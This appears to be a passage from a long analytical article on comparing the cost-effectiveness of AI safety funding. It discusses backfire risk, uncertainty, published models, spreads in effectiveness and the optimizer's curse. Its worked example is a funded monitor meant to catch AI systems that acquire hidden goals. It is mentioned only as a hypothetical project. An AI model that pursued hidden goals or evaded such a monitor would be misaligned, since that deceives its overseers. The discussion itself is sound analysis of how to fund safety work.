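The monitor's value also depends on the other safeguards. Suppose existing safeguards already stop 60% of the catastrophes that hidden goals would cause, and the monitor on its own would stop 10%. If it stops only catastrophes the others would stop, it adds nothing. If its successes are independent of theirs, it adds 4 percentage points, and if it stops only catastrophes the others miss, it adds all 10. Safeguards can also depend on each other. For example, an alarm is useless unless the company is willing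 to shut the system down. Testing several safeguards together would show how much each one adds, whereas testing them separately could count the same benefit twice.

### When safety work does harm

A real project can have a negative effect, but the model cannot represent one because all six inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their product is never negative. In a comment on Hazem's post, Dickens called the possibility of harm the biggest thing missing from the model. He believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development. He is less sure that work on current systems crowds out more important long-term research.

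Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that the hard part is making the impact positive at all. In his view, even useless research does harm because it takes attention away from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Neither comment measures how much harm the work has done. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, says that some people's work is probably net negative but that everyone disagrees about whose.

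A small acceleration could cancel the benefit of the donor's project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one more year of preparation before dangerous systems arrive would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each day lost then raises it by about 27 in a million. The $10 million project lowers it by 90 in a million. If a reliable monitor let companies release powerful systems a little over three days sooner, the project would do more harm than good, and nobody could detect such a small change in the pace of AI development.

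The example assumes that delay is good, which is not always true. Gan distinguishes dangers that come from training a stronger model from dangers that build up for as long as a model of a given strength is in use. Slower progress does not change the first kind and increases the second, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. The donor therefore has to estimate how her project affects the speed of progress and how that speed affects overall risk.

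Rethink Priorities included possible harm in its 2023 model, which the last part of this section describes. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the model's default for a small AI misalignment project was a 96.4% chance of no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good, and a bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. Counting the harm lowers the project's expected value by about 13%. If a bad effect were as large as a good one, the reduction would be 43%, and if it were more than 2.3 times as large, the project would do net harm. The size of a possible backfire therefore matters as much as its probability, and there is even less evidence about the size.

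Hazem suggested a simpler correction, in which each doubling of the field has a 90% chance of lowering risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, for an expected reduction of 8%. Dickens answered that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. That advice is useful to a donor because some projects are more likely to do harm than others. A technique that makes products more reliable is more likely to speed up their sale than a study of how to verify a treaty is.

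### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose the true value of each of the six inputs in the table could be three times higher or lower than the donor's estimate. If every error went the same way, the product would be wrong by a factor of 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729. Independent errors partly offset each other, so on a logarithmic scale six of the same size combine to √6 times one of them. Since log<sub>10</sub> 3 is 0.48, the product is uncertain by a factor of 10<sup>0.48 × √6</sup>, or about 15, in either direction. The project could therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 to 135 in a million per $1 million.

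This is an approximation, because a share of 0.5 can't be three times higher. The uncertainty in the probability of catastrophe is also probably larger. Published figures range from 0.38% to 25%, and each end of that range differs from the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) by a factor of about 8. Using 8 for the first input raises 15 to about 25.

With ranges this wide, the donor's result also depends on whether they multiply the inputs' medians or their averages. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of its median, and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average of the product is almost four times its median. Most of the difference comes from unlikely cases in which several inputs are high at once.

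Comparing two projects adds a second set of inputs, but the inputs they have in common cancel. Suppose another team wants to develop a training method that makes AI systems less likely to acquire hidden goals. The probability of catastrophe and the share of it that comes from hidden goals are the same for both projects, so the donor doesn't need to know either to rank them. This leaves eight independent inputs, and the ratio of the projects' values is uncertain by a factor of about 22 in either direction.

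| Comparison | What the projects share | Uncertainty of the ratio, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Two projects with nothing in common | Nothing | 45 times |
| The monitor and a safeguard against terrorists | Probability of catastrophe | 32 times |
| The monitor and the training method | Also the share from hidden goals | 22 times |
| Two teams building similar monitors | Also adoption and risk reduction | 9 times |

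The ratio of two values can therefore be less uncertain than either value. The value of each monitor project is uncertain by a factor of 15, but their ratio is uncertain by a factor of only 9. *Factoring cost-effectiveness*, a post from the Global Priorities Project, gives the example of cutting carbon emissions and helping communities adapt to climate change. Someone who is very unsure how bad climate change will be may be unsure how valuable each is, yet know fairly well how they compare. Similarly, a donor who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can agree on how the two monitors rank.

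Comparisons across causes lose most of this advantage. The donor also needs a value for the future and moral weights, which set how much one kind of being's welfare counts relative to another's. If the value of preventing an AI catastrophe is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, the value of the monitor project in lives saved is uncertain by a factor of about 200.

A very uncertain estimate can still justify a decision when the benefit is large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, infers from the value people place on their own lives that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. At that rate, lowering the risk by 9 in 100,000 is worth $900 to each person whom the catastrophe would kill. The project costs about three cents per American. Even if its benefit is 15 times smaller than the donor thinks, it is worth far more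 than it costs, provided it does no harm. In most of the scenarios he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even without counting future generations. But he adds that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is, which the six inputs are meant to estimate.

### Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities published its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model in 2023 to compare global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects on one scale, the equivalent of years of healthy life per $1,000. Users enter a range of values for each input, and the software calculates the result for 150,000 random combinations of those values. In each one, the project randomly succeeds, fails or backfires, so the results show how often the money would achieve nothing.

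In the model, an existential risk project changes the probability of extinction over a few decades, and its benefit is the number of years of human life that follow. The research organisation found that the result depended most on how long our successors survive and how fast they expand into space. Both are almost pure guesswork. The model has a separate part for research that may fail or not be adopted, but that part covers only global health and animal welfare. The model does not estimate an AI project's success, adoption and effect on risk separately.

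With a long future, the estimated value of existential risk work switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next, and settled down only after billions of draws. If nearly all the value comes from one draw in a million, a run of 150,000 draws has an 86% chance of missing it. Rethink Priorities also drew each input independently, and warned that a link between two of them could reverse the result. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, the expected value could be massively negative.

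In the forum discussion, a reader noticed that the default settings gave a large AI misalignment project a higher chance of having no effect than a small one. The developers at Rethink Priorities, who had concentrated on building a general tool, agreed that this looked wrong and said that all of the defaults "should be taken lightly". Their default time limit of 1,000 years was a compromise. The same reader thought it was much too short for people who care about the distant future and several times too long for those who care mainly about people who will be alive soon.

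Another commenter thought the defaults undervalued the long-term future by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>, and estimated that surviving the present dangers was worth 10<sup>70</sup> happy human lives. Someone else replied that this estimate would require the risk of extinction per century to fall to about 10<sup>−60</sup> with today's population. The value placed on the long-term future could determine whether AI safety beats bednets, but it doesn't affect the choice between two projects that prevent the same extinction. Rethink Priorities has since built another model, which it uses to rate whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the interventions they support.

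### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research (2023)* covers a prize, a workshop and a social event for machine learning professionals. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, a course, a student group and research stipends.

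The models estimate how much safety research a programme produces, but not how much that research reduces the risk of catastrophe. They measure research in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist deliberately misleading inputs). Other work is weighted up or down according to the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years expected with it minus the number expected without it.

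| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (students) | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By these figures, the social event produces a research year for about $35. Its cost-effectiveness depends on how many researchers change what they work on because of one evening, which is hard to establish. The donor also could not buy 29,000 research years with $1 million, because the conference needs only one such event. The Atlas Fellowship had aims outside technical AI safety that the model did not include.

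Comparisons between student and professional programmes depend heavily on timing. In the models, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because early work helps a new field grow. One year of research today is therefore worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a current undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because researchers will have more advanced AI systems to study, would value a year of research today at only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of about 26. The professional programmes rank in the same order at every discount rate tested, because they all affect research at about the same time.

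Published code made these models easier to criticise. One reader of the student analysis ran the code and asked where an assumption about tenfold differences in ability came from, since the average ability the program printed was one. The models are useful for choosing between training programmes, but they assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. A donor can't use them to compare a workshop with a campaign for a bill unless she estimates how much a research year lowers the risk.

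### Risk averted per researcher

Other people have tried to estimate that last step directly. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post written when the field had about 350 people, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The donor's invented project averts 90 microdooms. The post calls its models extremely naive, and simple arithmetic reproduces their results to within rounding.

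| Assumption | Calculation | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Growing from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk steadily by 10 percentage points | 0.1 / 9,650 | 10 |
| 100,000 people would lower it by 20 points, with logarithmic returns | 0.2 / (350 × ln 100,000) | 49 |
| The existing 350 people lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 0.1 / 350 | 286 on average |

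The highest figure is an average over people already in the field. A typical person in the field averts only 31 microdooms, and a newcomer would add less than the average. The logarithmic estimate depends on the size of the field, and it falls from 49 to 16 if the field has the roughly 1,100 people Hazem counts in 2025. The reduction of 10 or 20 percentage points is an assumption in every case, and doubling it would double the answer.

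The LessWrong estimates span an even wider range. In the pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the final risk by 1%. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%. A year of one person's work saves about 40 years of life in the pessimistic case and 1 million in the middle case, a difference of roughly 24,000 times. The assumed chance and size of the risk reduction account for a factor of 250. Both calculations multiply the reduction by all the years of life at stake, which implies either that the reduction is in percentage points or that extinction would otherwise be certain.

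Hazem's 2026 model is more detailed. It multiplies about 90 billion present and future people by the probability of catastrophe, the effect of research, a new researcher's contribution and the chance that nobody else would have made that contribution. He concludes that a new researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. He meant every assumption to be cautious, but says the result is very sensitive to inputs nobody knows. Lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% cuts his answer to $1 million a year, much further than simple multiplication would.

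A member of Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's published estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 25%, not the 0.75% attributed to it. Correcting that input alone would multiply the estimated benefit by about 33. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

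Public estimates for individual AI safety organisations are rarer. When Trazzi asked for them in September 2025, Dickens could point only to models the forecaster Nuño Sempere had made in 2021. Longview Philanthropy said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors, and the Manifund commenter thought large funders had little incentive to publish theirs. By April 2026 Manifund had published an analysis of AI safety YouTube channels, but was not preparing any others.

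Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested in the same discussion that it might be productive to state a worldview and then estimate what another million dollars would do for an intervention under that worldview. Donors who share the worldview could then debate the team, its chance of success and who would adopt its work, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

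## Whether effectiveness varies more between areas or within them

A donor with limited research time should spend most of it on whichever choice involves larger differences in effectiveness, the choice between areas or the choice between projects within an area. For example, if areas differ by a factor of 100 and the projects within them by a factor of three, she should spend most of her time choosing the area.

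### Splitting cost-effectiveness in two

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Factoring cost-effectiveness*, writes the cost-effectiveness of an intervention as a product:

cost-effectiveness of the intervention = cost-effectiveness of its area × leverage ratio

An intervention's leverage ratio is its cost-effectiveness divided by that of its area as a whole. In the earlier invented example, AI safety work did 0.05 units of good per $1 million and its best project did 0.5, so that project has a leverage ratio of 10. Work on pandemics did 0.005 units per $1 million, so a pandemic project would need a leverage ratio of 100 to match the AI safety project.

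Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If G is the cost-effectiveness of the intervention, C that of its area and L the leverage ratio, then log G = log C + log L. When C and L are independent, the variances also add:

Var(log G) = Var(log C) + Var(log L)

The square root of each variance is a log spread, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm. A log spread of 1.0 means a typical option is ten times better or worse than the middle one, and 0.5 means about three times.

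Suppose areas have a log spread of 1.0 and the projects within each area have one of 0.5. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so areas account for 80% of the total. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the best of ten areas would typically be about 35 times as good as the median area, and the best of ten projects in one area would be about six times as good as the median project. The donor therefore gains more from studying areas, provided that ranking areas and ranking projects cost the same and are equally reliable.

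How much of the variance in effectiveness lies between areas depends on where we draw their boundaries. Cotton-Barratt notes that the Against Malaria Foundation has one leverage ratio relative to global health and another relative to malaria treatment. Dividing global health into diseases moves some of the variance from within areas to between them, although the charities are unchanged.

Cotton-Barratt thought that areas probably vary more than leverage ratios do, even among areas that could plausibly be very valuable. He was quite uncertain about this, but it was one of his reasons for assessing areas first. He also suggested that data might show how much leverage ratios vary in practice.

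### What the datasets measured

Benjamin Todd collected data of this kind in 2023 for 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness*. He started from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord on about 100 health interventions in poor countries, taken from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. Ord found that the best interventions were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median. Todd wanted to know whether other fields had the same pattern.

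| Interventions | Top 2.5% against the mean | Top 2.5% against the median | Log spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, second edition | 11 times | 52 times | 0.96 |
| Health in poor countries, third edition | 10 times | 38 times | 0.73 |
| Public health in the UK | 15 times | 120 times | 1.13 |
| US social programmes that did good | 16 times | 68 times | 0.7 |
| US criminal justice only | 3 times | 4 times | 0.5 |
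| US school education only | 6 times | 21 times | 0.7 |
| Climate policies | 8 times | 18 times | 0.6 |
| Education in poorer countries | 20 times | 220 times | 0.5 as published |

The criminal justice ratios are calculated from the averages in Todd's article, because the ratios printed there don't match those averages. The last log spread is probably also a mistake. If the logarithms followed a bell curve with a spread of 0.5, the mean would be about twice the median, but in this dataset it is 11 times the median.

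In the main datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean and 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median. These figures depend on very few interventions. The climate dataset has about 20 policies, so its "top 2.5%" is a single policy.

About 70 of the 370 US social programmes (19%) did harm. The worst did far more harm than the typical harmful one, though the average over all 370 was still positive. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so log spreads leave these programmes out. *Counterproductive altruism* argues that the usual reasons for expecting a few interventions to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. If so, part of the value of studying projects comes from avoiding the harmful ones, and the variance formula leaves that part out.

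The datasets mostly use different units, so they provide little evidence about differences between areas. Health is an exception: the median intervention in poor countries produced 38 times as much healthy life per $1,000 as the median UK intervention did per £1,000. Because a pound is worth more than a dollar, the gap per dollar is larger. Even the top 2.5% of UK interventions did less per pound than the average intervention in poor countries did per dollar.

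If we weight the two areas equally, the choice of area accounts for only 36% of the total variance, despite the 38-fold gap between them. That gap gives a variance of 0.62 between the areas, while the average variance within them is 1.10.

The US programmes show the same pattern. Education programmes had four times the average return of criminal justice programmes. However, the log spread was 0.7 for all the US programmes together, 0.7 for education alone and 0.5 for criminal justice alone. If these two areas are typical, differences between areas account for roughly a quarter of the variance.

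Both calculations are biased towards showing more variance within areas, because errors in the estimates for single interventions add to that variance but mostly average out when we compare whole areas. If half of the measured variance within the two health areas is error, the true variance within them is 0.55, slightly less than the 0.62 between them. So we can't tell from the best available data whether effectiveness varies more between health areas or within them, even though researchers can measure health outcomes unusually well.

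### How much of the spread a donor could use

If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one of them wins, the payoffs differ enormously, but nobody could have gained by choosing tickets more carefully. Todd uses this example to explain why differences measured afterwards can exaggerate what a donor can achieve by choosing well. A log spread has the same problem because it includes luck.

He also objects to comparing the best intervention with the worst or the median, because someone who picks at random gets the mean on average. In Ord's data, the mean was more than four times the median. Comparing with the mean also limits how large the advantage can be. If no intervention does harm, the top 2.5% can't average more than 40 times the mean, because at 40 times they would be doing all the good. The measured ratios of 8 to 20 imply that they did 20% to 50% of it.

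Todd then adjusts for what a donor could know and fund today. Interventions that look best on noisy estimates usually turn out worse than they looked (GiveWell's later figure for bednets was about 15 times lower than the original), and other funders have already taken some of the best opportunities, such as childhood vaccination. But location can matter a lot, since the death rate from malaria in Burkina Faso is about 50 times that in India. He concludes that the best measurable interventions in an area are perhaps 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely.

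Research and lobbying are missing from nearly all of these datasets, because researchers can't easily test them in trials. Todd guesses, from his impression of other people's estimates, that including them would widen the difference by another factor of 2 to 10. This extra factor is the part of his estimate most relevant to AI safety, where research and policy make up much of the work. Overall, he considers it defensible to say that the best interventions are about 10 times as good as the mean, and perhaps as much as 100 times.

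In a 2020 survey that Todd cites, the median global health expert gave a higher figure, estimating that the best charity is 100 times as cost-effective as the average one. The question was about the single best charity, and many respondents may have taken "average" to mean the median, so the two figures are closer than they look.

### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

Todd thinks choosing an area matters more than choosing an intervention, because areas such as climate change and education often differ in effectiveness by a factor of 100 or 1,000, even after corrections like these. None of his datasets contains a gap that large. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* supports such a gap by arguing that some problems seem over 100 times as big as others, and some over 100 times as neglected. The biggest problems are often also the most neglected, so multiplying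 the two gives a factor of 10,000. 80,000 Hours suggests treating this as about 1,000, because there are strong counterarguments to acting on so large a difference.

The neglectedness figure at least starts from spending, which we can check. When 80,000 Hours wrote the page, it put annual spending at under $100 million for AI alignment and about $10 billion for preventing the worst pandemics. If returns are logarithmic and the problems are otherwise alike, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good in alignment. That advantage disappears if alignment is also 100 times less tractable, which is possible even within the range Kwa proposed.

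The figure for size depends mostly on moral assumptions. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive today would kill 16 times as many as one that killed 500 million. A donor can get a much larger ratio only by counting the future generations who would never exist. That view may well be right, but no survey of interventions could confirm it.

80,000 Hours also breaks the thousandfold difference into two steps. Working on global poverty instead of a typical social issue in a rich country might do 10 to 100 times as much good, and working on existential risk might do 10 to 100 times as much again. The 38-fold gap in the health data supports the first step, but no outcome data support the second.

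80,000 Hours has given very different figures for how much cause areas vary. Its older page *Some causes are better than others* claims a difference of at least ten times between plausibly good causes, but notes that the question "has not been thoroughly studied". *The world's biggest problems*, part of its career guide, puts the difference at over 100 times. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation's 2016 scores put AI risk more than 1,000 times above health in developing countries, under baseline assumptions that readers could change in a quiz. *EA cause areas are likely power law distributed too* extends the power-law pattern from interventions to areas by analogy, without measurements.

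A reader on the EA Forum asked why Todd's cautions about interventions shouldn't apply equally to areas. Todd agreed that they should, and said that regression to the mean is a bigger problem for estimates of areas than for estimates of interventions. He said he had tried to adjust for it but might not have adjusted enough.

Comparing with the mean also changes how much the choice of area seems to matter. Suppose nine areas do 1 unit of good per dollar and a tenth does 1,000. A donor who picks an area at random does about 101 units of good per dollar on average, so choosing the best area is only about 10 times as good as picking at random. But if she would otherwise have given in proportion to the world's spending, and only 0.01% of that goes to the best area, she would have done about 1.1 units of good per dollar, and choosing the best area is about 900 times as good.

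Todd's argument fits the second case, because he estimates that less than 0.001% of world GDP goes to targeted work on existential risk or ending factory farming, compared with about 10% on social issues in rich countries. A donor already deciding between AI safety and pandemics is much closer to the first case. Her choice of area still matters, but she can't expect a thousandfold gain from it.

### Advantages that multiply

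Another commenter on Todd's article thought that he had greatly underestimated the differences within areas. In their view, funders usually choose between projects that combine several advantages, rather than between direct actions such as installing solar panels and insulating homes. One such project is advocacy that moves much larger sums of public money towards a neglected technology that will later become cheap everywhere. The climate data cover current technologies one at a time, so they leave out the options that a careful climate funder would find most attractive.

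Kwa (2022), in *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers*, illustrates this reasoning with Ana, a software engineer who spends 10% of her income on socks for her colleagues. She could do about 40 times as much good by giving the socks to a homeless person with an income of $5,000, and further choices would multiply the benefit again. On a log scale, four independent advantages with a spread of 0.5 each combine to a spread of 1.0. Projects within an area could therefore differ enormously in effectiveness even if the area's direct interventions differ only modestly.

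Todd agreed that his data omit such projects, but replied that every added multiplier is another way for the project to fail completely. He also pointed out that even if 99% of the projects in an area achieve nothing, a funder who could reliably pick the other 1% would do only 100 times as well as the mean. He doubted that anyone can pick that well, especially in advocacy, where he put the chance of choosing something harmful above 1%. Overall, he estimated that careful selection does about 10 times as well as the mean, with a range of 3 to 100 times.

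The limit of 100 is correct, but it depends entirely on how selective a funder can be. If she could find the top 0.1%, the limit would be 1,000. A project with a small chance of doing harm can also still be among the best. A campaign with a 90% chance of doing great good and a 10% chance of doing equally great harm has 80% of the expected value it would have if the good were certain. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well funders can predict results, and Todd and the commenter agreed that someone should study how projects of this kind looked beforehand and how they turned out.

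### Reasons to expect smaller differences

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, thinks that many people in effective altruism exaggerate the differences both between areas and within them. He suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in expected value, and that those within the same field probably differ by less than about 5 times.

One of his reasons is that every charity has side effects. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is 147 times as good overall rather than 1,000 times. Work in one area also brings in people who later move to another. If 5% of those who join a less important cause move to a more important one, recruiting for the less important cause is worth about 5% as much as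 recruiting for the more important one.

Tomasik also argues that other funders tend to find outstanding opportunities eventually, so a donor's money adds less than it seems. He applied this to AI in 2014, when he guessed that technical work on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year. The returns looked immense, but he expected the field to become mainstream, which would make the early work a tiny part of the total. In late 2017 he added that this had largely come true. He accepted that early work might still be highly valuable if it caused the later growth.

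Tomasik calls these arguments weak and has no data behind the factor of 5, but it conflicts less with Todd's datasets than it first appears to. If the base-10 log of cost-effectiveness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs differ by less than a factor of 5. With the 0.96 that Todd reports for health in poor countries, about 40% do. Tomasik's figure therefore describes typical pairs fairly well. It is a much poorer guide to the gap between the best project and an average one, which matters more to a donor looking for the best.

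The argument resumed on the EA Forum in 2026, after a post objected to the common claim that the best charities are over 1,000 times as cost-effective as the average. The author traced the claim to Ord's paper and said that data on health interventions in poor countries can't support a statement about charities in general. Some readers replied that Todd's much lower estimate was too low. One noted that training a guide dog in Italy costs at least €25,000 and that the dog works for six to eight years. That comes to about €3,500 for each year a blind person has the dog. The reader thought that giving that money to one of GiveWell's top charities would clearly do much more than 10 times as much good.

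That comparison is between health in a rich country and health in poor countries, which Todd counts as separate areas. The reader counted both as one area, human health and wellbeing. The same gap is therefore evidence of large differences between areas under Todd's definition, but within an area under the reader's. Another participant suggested that the average US charity may do no good, in which case "1,000 times the average" has no meaning.

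### What carries over to AI safety

The thousandfold figure is for causes as different as AI risk and education, and it shouldn't be applied to research areas within AI safety. Much of it comes from differences in the size of the problem, which is the same for two research areas that address the same risk. If governance received a quarter as much money as technical research and the two were otherwise alike, logarithmic returns would mean that an extra dollar did four times as much good in governance. Differences in tractability could make the gap larger or smaller. So someone could accept all of Todd's claims about causes and still think that choosing a good project matters more than choosing between governance and interpretability.

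There is very little good evidence about how much AI safety projects differ in effectiveness. The five programmes in the Center for AI Safety's models have a log spread of about 1.3 in research years per dollar, wider than any dataset in Todd's collection. But those figures are modelled, and they leave out how much the research reduces risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* notes that a few papers get most of the citations and infers that most research has little value. Citations measure attention, and a widely cited paper may have no effect on what AI companies do.

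Experts have estimated even wider differences. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing pieces of research in pairs, and an app turned their answers into values. On average, a researcher's highest value was about 40 million times the lowest, a range of 7.6 orders of magnitude. The range was 5.1 orders of magnitude for one researcher and 12.6 for another. The researchers sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and gave inconsistent answers when similar comparisons were presented differently. Much of the range must therefore be error, so it is not a reliable measure of how much research projects differ.

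Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers* uses real measurements to compare channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Manifund started with videos because their data were easiest to get, and expected policy and technical work to be harder to assess. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the goal is for viewers to act. Even a perfect ranking of channels would not show the donor whether video is a better use of money than interpretability.

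The lack of data is partly a result of how the field developed. According to *My guess for the most cost effective AI safety projects*, AI safety had so much money for a while that people in the field didn't care about cost-effectiveness. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski proposed to collect the costs and research output of AI safety organisations, but raised no money. Data is also hard to collect because the field changes quickly. In the discussion that Trazzi started, a former GiveWell employee pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, whereas a type of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years.

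To settle the question, funders would need to record each grant's cost and a forecast of its results before paying for it. The sample should cover several research areas and include grants that failed. A few years later, two panels that hadn't seen the forecasts could independently score what each grant achieved. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 on a log scale but the two panels' scores correlated at 0.5, about half the variance would be error and the true standard deviation would be about 0.7. Funders could then compare the forecasts with the scores to estimate how much of the true variation was predictable, since donors can use only that part when choosing grants.

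Such a study could measure differences within a research area fairly soon, because the panels would be comparing similar results, like two monitors for hidden goals. Measuring differences between areas would be much harder, because the panels would have to decide how many working monitors are worth one law. That depends on how much each lowers the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

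## When a coarse comparison is enough

A donor can only act on differences between options that she can detect before she gives. Her estimates contain errors, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one she has overestimated. More detailed research is worthwhile if it reduces these errors enough to justify its cost. Often it doesn't, and in those cases a rough comparison of cause areas is enough.

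### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Regression to the mean is the tendency of options that look best on noisy estimates to look less good when measured again. An option usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be large and positive. The next measurement has a new error, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the option's lead tends to shrink.

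The 15-fold fall in the estimate for bednets is the clearest case in the data 80,000 Hours collected. In 2006, *Disease Control Priorities* credited them with 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell put the cost of saving a life at just under $5,000 in some countries, which is about 6 years per $1,000 if a life counts as 30 healthy years. Todd thinks donors had used up some of the best opportunities by then, but he attributes most of the fall to errors in the original figure. The original estimate for deworming was almost four times higher than for nets, at 333 years per $1,000, but GiveWell later rated the two about equally cost-effective.

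Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it would average about 2.

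The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, because a much better option usually wins without needing a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks in this case, in a correction that fixed a mistake in one of the paper's simulations.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value of a typical option of the same kind. The estimate keeps only a fraction of its distance from the typical value:

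fraction kept = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

A donor should expect 80% of an estimate's distance above the typical option to be real if errors are half as spread out as the true values, and 20% if they are twice as spread out. The second, more speculative estimate therefore has to be four times as far above the typical option as the first for the donor to treat the two as equal.

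Greg Lewis, a researcher whose method Todd describes, made a similar correction on a logarithmic scale. GiveWell had once estimated that bednets cost $45 per healthy year, or 2,222 years per $100,000. Lewis took the base-10 logarithm of 2,222 (3.35) and multiplied it by 0.9, his guess at the correlation between GiveWell's estimates and the truth. Converting the result back gave 1,028 years per $100,000, or $97 per healthy year. Even with estimates that good, the top intervention was only about half as cost-effective as it looked. Todd repeated the procedure with a correlation of 0.5, which cut the estimate 50-fold. By the same method, the actual fall from 90 to 6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, although one intervention isn't enough to establish that figure and errors didn't cause the whole fall.

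The size of the correction also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Lewis adjusts every estimate towards one healthy year per $100,000. If a typical intervention were ten times better than that, the corrected cost would be $77 instead of $97. He also assumed that the estimates vary no more than the true values. If errors make them vary more, the multiplier is the square of the correlation, 0.81, and the corrected cost is about $195. Researchers have some idea of what a typical global health intervention achieves, but nobody has measured this for AI safety.

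### What choosing the best estimate gains

Errors also limit how much the donor gains by choosing. If the logarithms of cost-effectiveness follow a bell curve, the gain from picking the apparent best of n options is:

expected log gain = correlation × log spread × expected maximum of n standard normals

The last term is the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for 20. The highest estimate is, on average, that many standard deviations above the middle of the estimates. The true value of that option is, on average, only that number times the correlation in standard deviations above the middle of the true values.

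Here is the rule with invented inputs. The last row shows how good the apparent best would look to someone who ignored the curse.

| | Five areas | 20 interventions, good estimates | 20 interventions, poor estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log spread | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correlation of estimates with truth | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected maximum | 1.16 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Expected log gain | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
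| **Gain over the median option** | **2.6 times** | **8.2 times** | **2.5 times** |
| Apparent gain | 7 times | 74 times | 23,000 times |

Detailed research on 20 interventions is worth far more than a coarse ranking of five areas if estimates have a 0.7 correlation with true values in both cases. If the correlation falls to 0.3 for the interventions, the research is worth no more than the coarse ranking, even though it covers four times as many options and they differ more in value. The top-ranked option also looks most impressive when estimates are poor, because large errors make the highest estimate more extreme.

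These gains are relative to the median option. Relative to the average result of picking at random, which includes the occasional very good pick, they fall to about 2, 5 and 2 times. The donor can also do both kinds of research. If differences between areas are independent of differences within them, the two gains multiply, giving 21 times with good estimates of interventions and 6 times with poor ones.

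The rule assumes a bell curve. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* found that a power law, which has more extreme values, also fits estimates for 93 global health interventions. In the author's simulations, the true values had fewer extremes than the estimates, as we would expect if errors stretch the top of the range. If the true values did follow a power law, choosing well would be worth more than the rule implies.

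### Paying for the research

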